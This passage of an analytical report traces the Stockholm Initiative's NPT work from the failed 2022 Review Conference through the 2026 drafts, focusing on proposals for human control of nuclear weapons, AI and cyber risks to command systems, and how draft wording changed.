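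Mukhatzhanova suggests that Russia had decided early that no compromise was possible, and was waiting for some other dispute to make the conference fail so that it would not have to object alone. The diplomats' impression that Russia took little part in the small-group talks fits this explanation. Many other states were unhappy with the text, as the Russian delegate insisted, but all of them were prepared to accept it.

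These accounts contain no evidence that Russia or any other state rejected the document because of emerging technologies. The other states' readiness to adopt it does not show strong support for the technology clause either, because most delegations found the draft disappointing and were willing to accept it as a whole to show that the treaty still worked.

The draft therefore has no standing as an NPT commitment. Wilton Park (2023), reporting on a conference about the treaty's future, noted that the draft had been "heavily negotiated" and that parties remained bound by their earlier commitments despite Russia's veto. In *2022 NPT Review Conference* (2022), the Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy expected the text to serve as an important but informal reference point. The draft calls risk reduction "neither a substitute nor a prerequisite for nuclear disarmament", and the 2025 paper backed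 by three of the nuclear-weapon states repeats these words exactly.

### What the conference did adopt

After Russia's objection, Zlauvinen turned to the procedural report, which covers the organisation of the conference and arrangements for the next review cycle. The parties also agreed to set up a working group on strengthening the review process. The proposal had been part of the draft final document, but Zlauvinen secured it as a separate decision.

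In the last draft, the working group would be open to all parties, meet close to the start of the next Preparatory Committee, and recommend ways to make the reviews more effective, transparent and accountable. Its mandate did not mention nuclear risk, technology or national reports. But elsewhere the draft linked accountability and transparency to better reporting on how states carry out the treaty, which gave the working group some room to take up the package's request for fuller national reports.

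## The group's turn to artificial intelligence and human control, 2023 to 2025

In May 2024, two months before the second preparatory session for the 2026 conference, the Stockholm Initiative asked all NPT parties to hold a "structured dialogue" on how AI, other disruptive technologies, and the cyber and outer space domains affect nuclear risk, and on how new technology could help reduce it. The request is in the group's working paper *Stepping up efforts* (2024), under risk reduction, one of its eight headings.

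The Berlin ministers had used the phrase "structured dialogue" in 2020, and the group acknowledged that it had taken most of the paper's proposals from the stepping stones. But the stepping stones did not mention AI, and they addressed the dialogue only to states with nuclear weapons. Opening the talks to all states gives those without nuclear weapons a part in them. It also makes frankness less likely, since no military would describe the weak points of its warning software to 190 other governments. The request is milder than the one in the risk reduction package, which asked the five nuclear-weapon states to work on steps against new risks from AI. The paper set no date or forum for the dialogue, and the group still did not ask for human control of nuclear weapons. Unlike the package, the paper stated plainly that risk reduction is no substitute for disarmament.

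AI was a minor subject for the group as a whole when the session opened in Geneva in July. The joint statement presenting the Stockholm Initiative's paper lists risk reduction among the topics but does not mention AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, published by the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, the institute held an event on AI and nuclear decision-making on the sidelines on the first day, and Susanne Riegraf, the German government's deputy commissioner for disarmament and arms control, gave the welcoming remarks.

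### Fourteen members instead of sixteen

Indonesia and New Zealand, both founding members, are missing from the 2024 paper. They had supported the revised package in August 2022, so they probably left in the 21 months between the two texts. The Government Offices of Sweden list the 14 remaining members without giving a date or reason for the departures, and neither country is known to have explained its decision publicly.

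The group's split over Ukraine in 2022 may be one cause, but it cannot be the only one. Ethiopia and Kazakhstan sided with Indonesia but stayed, while New Zealand had no such disagreement with the other members.

The departures left the group without a member in South-East Asia or Oceania. Nine of the 14 members now rely on American or NATO nuclear protection, up from seven of 16 in 2019, because Finland and Sweden have since joined NATO. In 2023, Paul and Ingram had advised the group to recruit more nonaligned countries.

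### What the chairs recorded in 2023 and 2024

Jarmo Viinanen of Finland chaired the 2023 session and Akan Rakhmetullin of Kazakhstan chaired the 2024 session. Both countries belong to the group. A chair has to report all views fairly, but also chooses which subjects to emphasise.

Reaching Critical Will's *2023 NPT Preparatory Committee ends with procedural turmoil* (2023) reports that Iran, Russia and Syria objected to Viinanen's recommendations for the next session as well as the summary, and that Viinanen withdrew the summary so that the committee could adopt its procedural report. But UNODA lists a separate text by the chair, dated 15 August 2023, with reflections on areas for focused discussion in 2024.

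The Stockholm Initiative built its 2024 paper on those reflections. The European Leadership Network's *Pragmatic steps forward*, a commentary on Viinanen's recommendations, highlighted accountability, the role of nuclear weapons in doctrine, and security assurances. The group's paper uses almost the same wording for three of its headings, so the headings probably came from the chair or from discussion of the chair's texts. None of the paper's eight headings is about technology, so the group had to put its request on AI under risk reduction.

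In 2024 wording seems to have passed the other way, from the group to the NPT Preparatory Committee's *Chair's summary* (2024). The summary's passage on a successor to New START shares more than thirty consecutive words with the group's paper, and both texts call risk reduction "a complement to ongoing disarmament efforts and advocacy". That paper is the likely source, although the group's members may have used the same sentences elsewhere.

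Rakhmetullin recorded that "some" states supported further work by the five nuclear-weapon states to stop AI and offensive cyber capabilities from multiplying nuclear risks. This is closer to the group's older package, which had also called for work by those five states, than to its 2024 wording on a dialogue among all states. In UN summaries, "some" normally means fewer than "many", the word Rakhmetullin used for supporters of no-first-use policies. Some states also cited the unknown effects of disruptive technologies as a reason to examine the risks of nuclear deterrence more closely. The disarmament part of the summary does not mention human control.

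Rakhmetullin also wrote a shorter set of reflections, the NPT Preparatory Committee's *Towards 2026* (2024), hoping to help states find common ground. The three-page text does not mention AI or cyber threats, perhaps because Rakhmetullin saw little prospect of agreement on them or had no room for them.

### The understanding between China and the United States

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political understanding, reached shortly before Biden left office, and it did not provide for inspection or for defining its terms further.

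China's agreement still changed the diplomatic position. Until then, the only joint commitment to human control by nuclear-weapon states had come from three NATO allies, in a 2022 paper that also condemned Russia. Now four of the five nuclear-weapon states had accepted the principle in some form, while Russia had joined neither text.

Five months later, in *Navigating the potential impact of emerging technologies on nuclear disarmament, arms control* (2025), the Stockholm Initiative asked all five to make the commitment. The paper is dated 25 April, three days before the last preparatory session. The group also welcomed the three-power paper and the understanding between China and the United States. There is no record of how the members came to include the request, but China's agreement must have made it easier, because human control no longer looked like a Western demand.

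### The risks described in the 2025 paper

The 2025 paper was the group's first devoted entirely to technology. The group took its mandate from the 2022 Review Conference, where, it wrote, "a call was made" for more dialogue on emerging technologies. That call comes from the draft final document that Russia rejected. The group did not mention that the conference never adopted the draft, so a reader could easily mistake the call for an agreed commitment. The group was more careful about the treaty itself, conceding that managing emerging technologies does not directly implement Article VI, the disarmament article, and claiming only that it can play "a supportive role".

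The Stockholm Initiative's main worry about AI was that software would lead people to misread events. A model may be badly designed or trained on biased data, such as records of peacetime exercises that don't resemble war. Someone may also use it for a task it wasn't built for, or tamper with it. The group also pointed to interactions between AI applications and regional and global conflicts. For instance, one country's software might classify a rival's defensive alert as preparation for an attack and recommend an alert in response, which the rival's software would then detect.

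The cyber section covers attacks that manipulate, disrupt or disable parts of nuclear command and control. The group's example is a false warning signal that persuades leaders of an "imminent attack".

The third danger is counterspace technology, because many command systems depend on satellites for early warning, navigation and secure communication. A country that loses a warning satellite in a crisis has less information when it needs it most.

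This account is sound but general. The group cited no incidents, did not estimate how likely any of these failures are, and did not discuss which countries already use AI in their command systems. It also left out entanglement, although the Berlin ministers had wanted states to reverse it and the satellites the group mentioned often serve conventional forces as well.

The word "automation" appears only once, in a passage about how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks civilian nuclear material. The risk section does not discuss older, rule-based software in warning and launch systems, which can also raise a false alarm or carry out an order without a person involved. A promise of human control would apply to any machine, including one running such software, but a report on "emerging technologies" could leave this software out.

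### The claimed benefits for verification

About a quarter of the paper covers benefits. Sensors could send inspectors data in real time, and satellites could track nuclear facilities and missile movements. AI could search the resulting mass of data for signs of a treaty violation, or model the effects of different arms reductions. The Stockholm Initiative expected AI to help the IAEA with data analysis and "anomaly detection", or finding records that do not fit the usual pattern.

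These uses are safer than AI in missile warning because nobody has to respond within minutes, so there is time to correct a mistake. If a program wrongly flags a shipment of uranium, an inspector can ask for documents or visit the site.

The group was less convincing when it suggested that remote monitoring could reduce the need for on-site inspections, and its paper does not discuss the limits of such monitoring. In the paper's cyber section, the group warns that intruders can falsify data, and a government that wanted to cheat would have a strong motive to do this to a sensor on its own territory. On-site inspectors are one of the better protections against it. Satellites also cannot see inside closed buildings, so they are much better at counting missile silos than stored warheads.

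The benefits may still have been politically useful. Alvira (2025), in *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*, argues that states should highlight the technical uses of AI, particularly its support for IAEA inspections, because AI in nuclear command is likely to meet resistance and even backlash. A government that refuses to discuss its warning systems might still agree to talk about inspection software, though this easier subject could then take up all the discussion time.

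### Dialogue, non-interference, reports and reviews

The Stockholm Initiative encouraged the five nuclear-weapon states to use the P5 process, and talks with other countries, to reach a common understanding of how emerging technologies affect their command systems and decisions. They would then identify measures "through a common framework". Officials might begin by agreeing which uses of AI are harmless, such as predicting when a part will need replacing, and which are dangerous, such as judging whether an attack is under way. Other governments could find out that a meeting had taken place, but would have to rely on the five states' accounts of what happened there.

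Britain's view of the P5 process suggests that the framework would be hard to achieve. The UK Government's *Draft national report pursuant to actions 20 and 21* (2025) states that Britain had attended several P5 meetings since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, most recently in December 2024, but that the exchanges were not a format for negotiating binding measures. However, a shared list of dangerous uses would not have to be binding.

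The group's request on cyber threats was much firmer than its earlier ones. The group said the five nuclear-weapon states "should commit to refrain from any attacks or interference" in the nuclear command systems of other states. Sweden's 2019 paper had referred vaguely to agreements and best practices, and the Berlin ministers had asked only for dialogue. The new wording covers the systems of all other states, including nuclear-armed countries outside the NPT, and "any" interference would include jamming a warning satellite as well as hacking a computer.

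To keep the promise, a government would have to instruct its cyber and space forces to avoid certain targets. It would have difficulty identifying them, because states rarely disclose which networks and satellites carry nuclear orders, and many of these also carry ordinary military traffic. A spy who only reads messages may not be interfering with anything, but the victim cannot easily distinguish spyware from a tool planted for later sabotage.

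Outsiders could not check whether a country was keeping the promise. The country under attack might discover an intrusion, but it would then have to identify the culprit and decide whether to admit that its nuclear network was vulnerable. The promise could still be worth making, because it would give officials a reason to reject a risky operation and a government caught breaking it would suffer politically.

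The group also wanted all parties, and the five in particular, to report regularly on concrete steps they were taking or planning against risks from emerging technologies. This is the easiest request to monitor, since anyone can see whether a report exists and compare it with the previous one, although outsiders cannot verify that it is true. One starting point for comparison is the British draft of March 2025, which lists several measures against nuclear risk, including missiles not aimed at any state and submarines "at several days' notice to fire", but describes no step concerning AI in its disarmament section. The submarine measure may do more against a false alarm than most promises about software, because it gives people days to discover the error, but outsiders cannot verify it either.

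A fail-safe review is a state's own independent examination of the safety, security and reliability of its nuclear weapons and related systems. The Stockholm Initiative encouraged nuclear-weapon states "that have not yet done so" to hold one, which implies that at least one already had. The reviews should cover existing and foreseeable threats, including those from emerging technologies.

The group did not set out a procedure. A government would presumably give security clearance to people outside the normal chain of command and let them look for ways the system could fail. For an AI model, they might ask what data it learned from, how it behaves when a sensor breaks, and whether officers can still do their work after switching it off. They would report to the government, which would decide what to fix.

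A state can carry out such a review without a rival's cooperation, which makes it a good example of what Sweden originally meant by a stepping stone. It is also the only measure requested in the paper that would have someone with access to the secret systems look for faults. If the government announced the review, other countries could confirm that it had taken place, but not that the reviewers were independent or that anyone acted on their findings. A state could publish the reviewers' names, their terms of reference and the number of recommendations it had accepted without revealing a weakness. The group did not ask for this, although it did want governments to discuss national safety measures with each other.

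The members called on all states to adhere to the Outer Space Treaty, which prohibits placing nuclear weapons in orbit. That ban does little about the danger they had described, since a ground-based missile or jammer can disable a warning satellite. The non-interference promise addresses that danger more directly.

### What a promise of human control covers

In its formal recommendation, the Stockholm Initiative asked nuclear-weapon states to "commit or reaffirm their commitment" to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The group worded the principle differently elsewhere in the same paper. In the section on AI risks, it wrote that decisions about "deployment or employment" must always remain with humans, and in an earlier paragraph it suggested a joint commitment covering decisions that "could lead to" nuclear use.

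"Employment" is the military term for use. "Deployment" is wider, and would include decisions to send a missile submarine to sea or move weapons out of storage. A rival may respond to such preparations as if an attack were coming. Both words refer to what a government decides to do with its weapons, so they don't cover detecting an attack, or passing on and carrying out an order.

The 2022 commitment by France, the United Kingdom and the United States applies to actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision, so it covers actions both before and after the decision. The table below compares the phrases by stage of command.

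| Wording | Sensing and assessment | Decision | Order and execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm Initiative, "deployment or employment" | Not covered | Use, and earlier decisions to deploy | Not covered |
| Stockholm Initiative, decisions that "could lead to" use | Arguably covered where an officer decides that a warning is real | Covered | Unclear |
| Stockholm Initiative, formal recommendation | Not covered | Use only | Not covered |
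| China and the United States, 2024 | Not covered | Use only | Not covered |
| Three powers, 2022 | Covered if "critical" | Taken for granted | Covered if "critical" |

The group thus welcomed the widest commitment but asked for a narrower one. It also slightly understated the three-power text, mentioning only human "involvement" where the three had promised "control and involvement". The members may have thought that a promise limited to the decision was the most that all five would accept, since China had already agreed to it. If so, the choice was reasonable, but the request did not cover most of the chain of command.

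### A worked illustration: one false alarm in ten years

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that an AI system checks a country's sensors for a missile attack once a minute and raises a false alarm once every ten years on average, or once in more than five million checks. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, and that the system never misses one.

Over 1,000 years, the system would raise about 100 false alarms and 1 true one, so the probability that a given alarm is real is 1/101, or about 1%. A president who hears only that the system makes one error in five million checks could easily forget how rare real attacks are and wrongly conclude that the alarm is almost certainly real.

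Now suppose that only the president can order a launch and, with a few minutes to decide, orders one in response to 1 in 20 false alarms. That would mean 5 mistaken launches in 1,000 years, or a risk of 0.5% a year. Over 30 years the risk is 1 − 0.995³⁰, or about 14%. A human would have made the decision each time, so the country would have kept the promise the group asked for.

Human checks at the assessment stage could reduce the risk considerably. If officers compared each alarm with raw data from a different type of sensor and stopped 9 out of 10 false ones, only 10 would reach the president in 1,000 years, and the risk over 30 years would fall to about 1.5%. But if the officers saw only the AI system's summary, they might stop just 1 false alarm in 10, and the risk would remain at about 13%. People are involved at the assessment stage in both cases, so even the three-power wording would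 not clearly rule out relying on the summary alone.

The results depend heavily on how often a president would believe a false alarm, which nobody knows. A second check also uses up minutes and could lead officers to dismiss a real attack. Governments that plan to fire before incoming missiles land would take these drawbacks seriously. The argument for the extra check is very strong for a government that can wait.

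### Is a vague pledge worth having?

Alvira describes the discussion of AI at NPT meetings so far as "vague and overarching", and the criticism fits the group's request. The members did not define control or say how much time or information a person needs to exercise it. A state could promise human control without changing anything, and no outsider could show that it had broken the promise. Governments may also treat the matter as settled once they have all endorsed the wording.

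Supporters can reply that a shared norm has to come first. Five governments that keep their command systems secret from each other will not start by inspecting each other's software. But they can agree on a one-sentence norm, and other states can then ask each of them how it applies that norm. An officer or engineer working within one of the command systems could also cite it when objecting to a new program. The Stockholm Initiative took roughly this view of its work, writing that greater awareness could "prepare the ground for specific and meaningful steps".

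This is a good argument for starting with a promise, but it doesn't justify a narrow one. A norm can name the stages of command it covers without revealing secrets, as the three-power paper had already done. The group could have asked China and Russia to accept that wording, or asked all five to explain which actions they regard as critical. Its requests for reports and fail-safe reviews partly make up for this omission, because they would give governments an occasion to provide the missing detail.

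### New technology and security assurances

Five days after the technology paper, the Stockholm Initiative submitted *Steps to strengthen negative security assurances to non-nuclear-weapon States* (2025). In paragraph 20, the members asked nuclear-weapon states to clarify, as fully as possible, what emerging technologies mean for their existing assurances. The paper lists 13 sponsors, without explaining why Argentina is not among them.

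The request is easiest to understand in light of British policy. Britain promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT unless they are in material breach of their non-proliferation obligations. But it reserves the right to review this promise in response to a future threat from weapons of mass destruction, or from "emerging technologies that could have a comparable impact", and it does not identify those technologies. A non-nuclear-weapon state therefore cannot tell whether Britain might withdraw its promise over, for example, a cyber attack that shut down hospitals and power stations. The group did not name Britain, but it wanted this kind of uncertainty removed.

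Britain could meet the request by publishing a list or a threshold, but nobody could be sure that a British government would respect it in a war. Britain also has a reason not to answer, because it regards deliberate ambiguity about when it might use nuclear weapons as part of deterrence.

### Reactions at the 2025 session

No nuclear-weapon state is known to have replied directly to the technology paper. Reaching Critical Will's *Working papers submitted to the 2025 NPT Preparatory Committee* lists 42 papers, and the group's is the only one with emerging technologies in its title. France submitted six papers by itself, on subjects including inspections and nuclear tests. Russia wrote about gender equality and the Middle East, and China submitted one paper on the treaty's role in peace and development.

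The Western nuclear-weapon states came closest to answering the group in a joint paper on reducing the risk of nuclear conflict, which the NPT Preparatory Committee issued on 30 April. Nine members of the Stockholm Initiative sponsored it alongside France, the United Kingdom and the United States. It lists the group's working papers among the sources of existing risk reduction proposals. This was a warmer acknowledgement than in 2022, when the three countries only noted the group's proposals with interest.

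On technology, the sponsors wanted states to commit to "better understanding and identifying vulnerabilities and opportunities" related to disruptive new technologies, partly through a dialogue that includes non-nuclear-weapon states. Williams quotes a very similar clause from the 2022 negotiations, which would have had nuclear-weapon states "minimize" vulnerabilities. The 2025 version replaces "minimize" with "identify", adds opportunities and drops the earlier reference to cyber capacities. It does not mention AI or human control, although the three nuclear-weapon states among the sponsors had been committed to human control since 2022. Nine members of the group thus put their names to a considerably weaker text than the one they had submitted five days earlier, presumably so that the three nuclear-weapon states would co-sponsor it.

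Sweden had other channels to these governments. The joint paper refers to a series of meetings on the risk of nuclear conflict that began in Stockholm in May 2024 and continued in Geneva and New York. The UK Government reported taking part in a Swedish initiative on the same subject, probably this series. The paper's subject also had support beyond its sponsors. The Philippines delivered a joint statement on it at the session on behalf of 35 states, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Editorial Preface* (2026).

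Other disputes dominated the session. *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting* (Kuramitsu, Shetty and Kimball, 2025) lists concerns about Ukraine, China's growing arsenal, nuclear tests, and American and Russian weapons stationed in other countries, but does not mention AI. The United States sent a less senior delegation than in earlier years and contrasted its openness about its own arsenal with China's secrecy. A package to strengthen the review process came close to consensus, but disagreements among nuclear-armed states, including China, emerged on the final day and ended any chance of agreeing on recommendations for the conference.

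The chair, Harold Agyeman of Ghana, therefore issued recommendations on his own authority. Paragraph 18 of the NPT Preparatory Committee's *Recommandations formulées par la présidence de la troisième session du Comité préparatoire* (2025) is the clearest sign that the group's request was heard. It notes the need for more awareness of the opportunities and risks of emerging technologies, and stresses that, until nuclear weapons are eliminated, the states that have them must reaffirm their commitment to human control over decisions related to their use.

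Both points closely resemble the group's paper, which also paired risks with opportunities and asked states to reaffirm the commitment. The paper is a plausible source, but not the only one. Agyeman extended human control to delivery systems as well as weapons and referred to the need for an international legal instrument on emerging technologies, neither of which the group had asked for. The word "reaffirm" implied that all five had already made the commitment, but Russia had not joined either existing text. The disarmament section of the recommendations leaves out the group's requests on non-interference and fail-safe reviews.

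In the autumn of 2025, Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor* reported that more delegations than ever at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee were worried about AI in nuclear command systems. Mozambique warned that decision-support algorithms "now permeate early-warning and command systems", shortening the time for decisions and weakening human judgment. Public evidence of how far AI has entered these systems is too limited to support the word "permeate". Mozambique's concern did, however, cover the stages before a leader decides, which the group's formal request for human control had left out.

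## Human control in the 2026 Review Conference drafts

The last draft from the 2022 Review Conference did not mention human control of nuclear weapons. The next conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. The first draft of its outcome document mentioned human control, as did the second revision eleven days later. The president, Do Hung Viet, dropped the subject from the third revision, two days before the conference ended. The conference then failed because of a dispute over Iran that did not involve AI.

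### What the group's members brought to New York

The Stockholm Initiative's main text on the subject was still its technology paper of April 2025. None of the first fifteen working papers on UNODA's list for the conference is from the group. South Korea, a member, told the disarmament committee on 1 May that the Initiative had submitted a paper on human control, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations (2026). It was probably referring to the 2025 paper, because it used that paper's wording when it asked nuclear-weapon states to "commit or reaffirm their commitment". South Korea added that 63 states had endorsed the principle at a summit on military AI in Seoul.

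Two other members, Spain and Argentina, mentioned the group that afternoon. Spain said the Initiative had presented several papers in the current review cycle. It also called for nuclear risk reduction measures that take account of emerging technologies. Argentina, which was not listed on the group's 2025 paper on security assurances, confirmed that it still took part and said it hoped the final document would draw on the group's papers. Neither country asked for human control in its speech, but speakers had only five minutes, and Spain posted a longer version of its statement online.

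Switzerland had led the drafting of the group's risk reduction package, and it made risk reduction one of its two priorities for the conference. However, it referred delegates to a different text, WP.12, *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear Conflict*, which came from a wider group of states. It also announced a joint statement on risk reduction by more than 40 governments. Australia also recommended WP.12 and gave missile launch notifications, further discussions on doctrine and new hotlines as examples of the paper's proposals. Switzerland's own statement did not mention AI. Its other priority was reporting. In WP.7, Switzerland, Ireland and New Zealand had proposed that nuclear-weapon states discuss their national reports with other parties in person.

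The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* (WP.32, 2026) credits the Stockholm Initiative for its work on nuclear risk. Four of the paper's twelve sponsors, Canada, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, also belong to the Stockholm Initiative. The paper's section on risk lists eleven kinds of measure, including lower alert levels, less entanglement and crisis-proof communication lines, but not human control. Those four governments had asked for human control a year earlier as members of the Stockholm Initiative.

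WP.32 also recommends minimising "vulnerabilities related to potentially disruptive new technologies and cyber capacities". The same words appear in the clause that Williams quotes from the 2022 negotiations, which resembles the Berlin stepping stones. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative said its recommendations were largely based on its own earlier papers, so it may have supplied the 2022 clause itself. That possibility makes the link to Berlin less likely, though the group could also have copied the words from a 2022 draft.

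### AI in the disarmament committee

On the afternoon of 1 May 2026, 12 of the 29 statements in the disarmament committee's general exchange mentioned AI. The record of the committee's meeting on 4 August 2022 does not mention it. The comparison is rough because the 2022 record is a summary and the 2026 text is a transcript, but AI had clearly become a much more common concern.

Costa Rica gave the fullest argument, saying that AI in nuclear command systems shortens decision time, creates a risk of miscalculation and weakens human oversight. It also argued that human control over nuclear use is a legal obligation as well as a sensible precaution, because humanitarian law requires humans to take decisions that affect people's lives and dignity. The Holy See raised similar dangers and wanted efforts to prohibit and regulate such technologies in relation to nuclear weapons. Nepal feared that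 AI would undermine existing safeguards and make unintended escalation more likely. Italy was more open to the technology and wanted states to examine whether AI in decision-making would affect stability, and also how AI might help to reduce risk and verify disarmament.

No speaker that afternoon opposed human control, but those who supported it wanted people to control different things.

| Speaker | What people should control or take part in |
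|---|---|
| Costa Rica, South Korea | Decisions on using nuclear weapons |
| Belgium | Nuclear decision-making, through "meaningful human involvement" |
| France, the United Kingdom and the United States | Actions critical to informing and executing a decision on use |
| United Kingdom, speaking for itself | Its own nuclear weapons, through "human political control" |
| Chile, El Salvador | Nuclear weapons and their delivery systems |
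| Nepal | Nuclear command, control and communication systems |

Nepal's request is the most useful against a false alarm because it covers the sensors and networks that could mislead a leader. South Korea kept to the narrower scope of the group's 2025 recommendation. The British phrase is hard to interpret, but it is probably meant to assure other countries that only the prime minister can authorise a launch. It does not specify what officers and machines do before and after the authorisation.

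France, the United Kingdom and the United States repeated their 2022 commitment almost word for word and added that the "ultimate decision" to use nuclear weapons should never be delegated to AI. The 2022 paper had not mentioned AI. The addition makes clear that the commitment applies to AI, but it concerns only the last step, which no government has proposed to automate. For the earlier steps, the three states still relied on the word "critical", which they did not define.

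The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by the Chinese Delegation at the Main Committee I (Nuclear Disarmament)* (2026) does not mention AI or human control. Much of it criticises "a certain nuclear superpower", evidently the United States. China asked the five nuclear-weapon states to renounce first use and to keep implementing their statement of January 2022. It later proposed calling on them to give up the idea of permanently possessing nuclear weapons, as CGTN (2026) reported on 13 May. China had accepted the principle of human control in its 2024 understanding with the United States, and may have had other priorities in New York.

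Russia spoke that afternoon only to answer criticism. It accused NATO of aggression and of building up its forces, and did not discuss AI.

### The first draft and its revisions

Viet circulated the first draft, called the zero draft, on 6 May and a revision a week later. The zero draft referred to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' account of the closing day. It also contained measures against the risks of emerging technologies, including entanglement and "interference in communications and command and control".

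All three points are on the Stockholm Initiative's agenda, so the zero draft was much closer to the group's proposals on command systems than the last draft of 2022 was. But the evidence that it borrowed from the group is mostly of the weaker kind, where the measure is the same but the wording differs.

The group's formal recommendation on human control covered decisions to use nuclear weapons, whereas the zero draft covered the weapons themselves. The zero draft's wording is closer to Chile's and El Salvador's statements, and to the recommendations that Harold Agyeman issued as chair in 2025, which extended to delivery systems. The difference could matter for weapons such as the Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo that Russia is developing to travel long distances without a crew. If a president ordered its launch, that would satisfy a promise of human control over the decision, but it is doubtful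 whether anyone would still control the weapon hours later.

The zero draft's reference to interference more strongly suggests a link to the group, which in 2025 had asked the nuclear-weapon states to refrain from "any attacks or interference" in each other's command systems. But the group wanted a promise not to interfere, while the zero draft referred to mitigating the risk, which a state could do by protecting its own networks while continuing to probe those of its rivals. Entanglement appears in the Berlin stepping stones but not in the group's 2025 paper, and WP.32 is a more recent possible source for it.

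Viet told delegates on the morning of Monday 18 May that the second revision, NPT/CONF.2026/CRP.2/Rev.2, had gone out the previous evening, according to a United Nations transcript (2026). Nobody had been nominated to chair the drafting committee, so the conference began going through the text in plenary, paragraph by paragraph.

The wording on human control had become quite demanding by the second revision. That draft called for the "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" over nuclear weapon systems and also sought to reduce the risks of AI, according to *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026), an analysis published while the negotiations were still under way.

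The words "full and effective" set a standard that the Stockholm Initiative had not proposed, and a hurried approval of a machine's recommendation would hardly meet it. The draft could have specified how much time or information a person needs, but even this short phrase would have given other governments something to ask about. The words "at all times" also occur in the British and Nepalese statements of 1 May, but they are too common to identify a source.

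The second revision also urged the nuclear-weapon states to agree on measures to prevent nuclear war, including the "lowest feasible levels of alert" and "notification and data exchange agreements". WP.32 lists the second measure verbatim, so the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative is a more likely source for it than the Stockholm Initiative, whose package included proposals for hotlines and joint data centres.

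### How the text disappeared

In the third revision, Viet cut the document from 112 paragraphs to 52. Elbahtimy dates the revision to 21 May, but Viet told the plenary that day that the secretariat had sent it out "last night", according to another United Nations transcript (2026), so it was available on the evening of 20 May.

All the language on human control was gone, and a list of topics for reducing risk instead included "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies". This was very similar to the last draft of 2022, in which the five nuclear-weapon states would have discussed the "potential implications" of such technologies. The main difference is the mention of benefits. The Stockholm Initiative's 2025 paper had also paired risks with benefits, so the remaining wording resembles the least demanding part of that paper.

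Viet also weakened the rest of the passage on risk. The nuclear-weapon states would now only "explore voluntary measures", and he added the clause "there are no one-size-fits-all measures". The wording closely resembles China's statement of 1 May that there were no "one size fits all" measures of nuclear transparency and that states should "explore" such measures on a "voluntary" basis. Three shared expressions in such a short passage make China a plausible source, although China was discussing transparency and the draft passage was about risk reduction.

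The fourth and last revision was NPT/CONF.2026/CRP.2/Rev.4. Viet gave this number on the closing day, and the American delegate also referred to "revision 4". Elbahtimy's comparison shows that human control was already missing from the third revision. The United Nations compares the fourth revision only with the zero draft, so its account could suggest that human control was removed at the end.

The two accounts also seem to disagree about the rest of the passage on risk, but they can both be right. The United Nations describes the fourth revision's references to crisis communication, military contacts and voluntary measures as more developed than the zero draft's. Elbahtimy considered the third revision softer and less detailed than the second. The drafters may have added detail in mid-May and later removed only part of it.

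The table follows the wording through the drafts and compares it with the group's 2025 paper.

| Text | Human control | Technology and command systems |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholm Initiative, April 2025 | Commit to it for decisions to use nuclear weapons | No interference in command systems; reports and fail-safe reviews |
| Zero draft, 6 May 2026 | Maintain it over nuclear weapons | Measures against risks, including entanglement and interference |
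| Second revision, 17 May | "Full and effective", "at all times" | Reduce the risks of AI |
| Third revision, 20 May | Not mentioned | Discuss risks and benefits |
| Fourth revision, 22 May | Not mentioned | Discuss risks and benefits |

### Who objected?

Some commentators have named Russia as the state that objected to the text on human control. This is plausible, but the transcripts do not confirm it. Russia raised no such objection in the disarmament committee on the afternoon of 1 May or in the plenary on the afternoon of 18 May.

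The plenary had little chance to discuss the subject that day. Late in the session it had reached only operative paragraph 6, and Viet warned delegates that 85 paragraphs remained, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2026), a transcript of the meeting. At the end of the afternoon the plenary was still discussing safeguards, the IAEA's checks on civilian nuclear material. Viet had also invited delegations to send proposals in writing. When he presented the third revision, he declined to go through it paragraph by paragraph and offered private consultations instead. A government could therefore have had the text removed without speaking against it in public. Elbahtimy expected the change to satisfy "states reluctant to commit to binding constraints on military AI", but did not name them.

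The case against Russia is circumstantial. It was the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states that had not accepted human control in any of the known joint texts, and a promise covering weapons as well as decisions might have caused difficulties for its Poseidon. Russia was also trying to narrow the draft's language on disarmament. On 18 May it wanted to remove the words "disarmament and" from a description of the treaty as the cornerstone of the disarmament and non-proliferation regime, arguing that the treaty creates no disarmament regime. It also proposed deleting a reference to disarmament commitments from another paragraph, but neither change concerned AI.

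The positions of the other four are also inconclusive. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had endorsed human control in the same committee three weeks earlier, so they had no obvious reason to oppose the principle. They could have objected to the wording, because "full and effective" control "at all times" is stricter than control over actions that a government itself considers critical. China did not mention human control in the available statements, but it wanted a shorter text. On the morning of 18 May it suggested that everyone accept deletions and set disputes aside.

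It is also possible that no single state was responsible, because Viet was removing almost anything on which he did not expect agreement. By the last draft, he had also dropped references to no first use, a successor to New START, North Korea and a halt to the production of fissile material for weapons. On 18 May, Germany complained that the call for a halt to production had already disappeared, although "many, many delegations" had asked for it.

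Members of the Stockholm Initiative asked for deletions too. The second revision noted discussions about nuclear sharing, under which American nuclear weapons are stationed in allied countries, and about extended deterrence, or the nuclear umbrella. The Netherlands called extended deterrence vital to its security and asked Viet to delete the paragraph. Germany wanted him either to delete it or to add the other disputed subjects. Italy, Poland and Belgium also opposed it. Egypt, on behalf of the Arab Group, and South Africa wanted to keep it as a basis for further discussion, but the paragraph does not appear in the last draft. Malaysia had already criticised governments that call for disarmament while relying on nuclear deterrence, and this debate was likely to strengthen the impression that the criticism applied to some of the Initiative's members.

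### The dispute over Iran

Iran's nuclear programme was a much harder problem. The IAEA's governing board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel and the United States had attacked Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025 and again in early 2026. The zero draft discussed the findings and the attacks at length.

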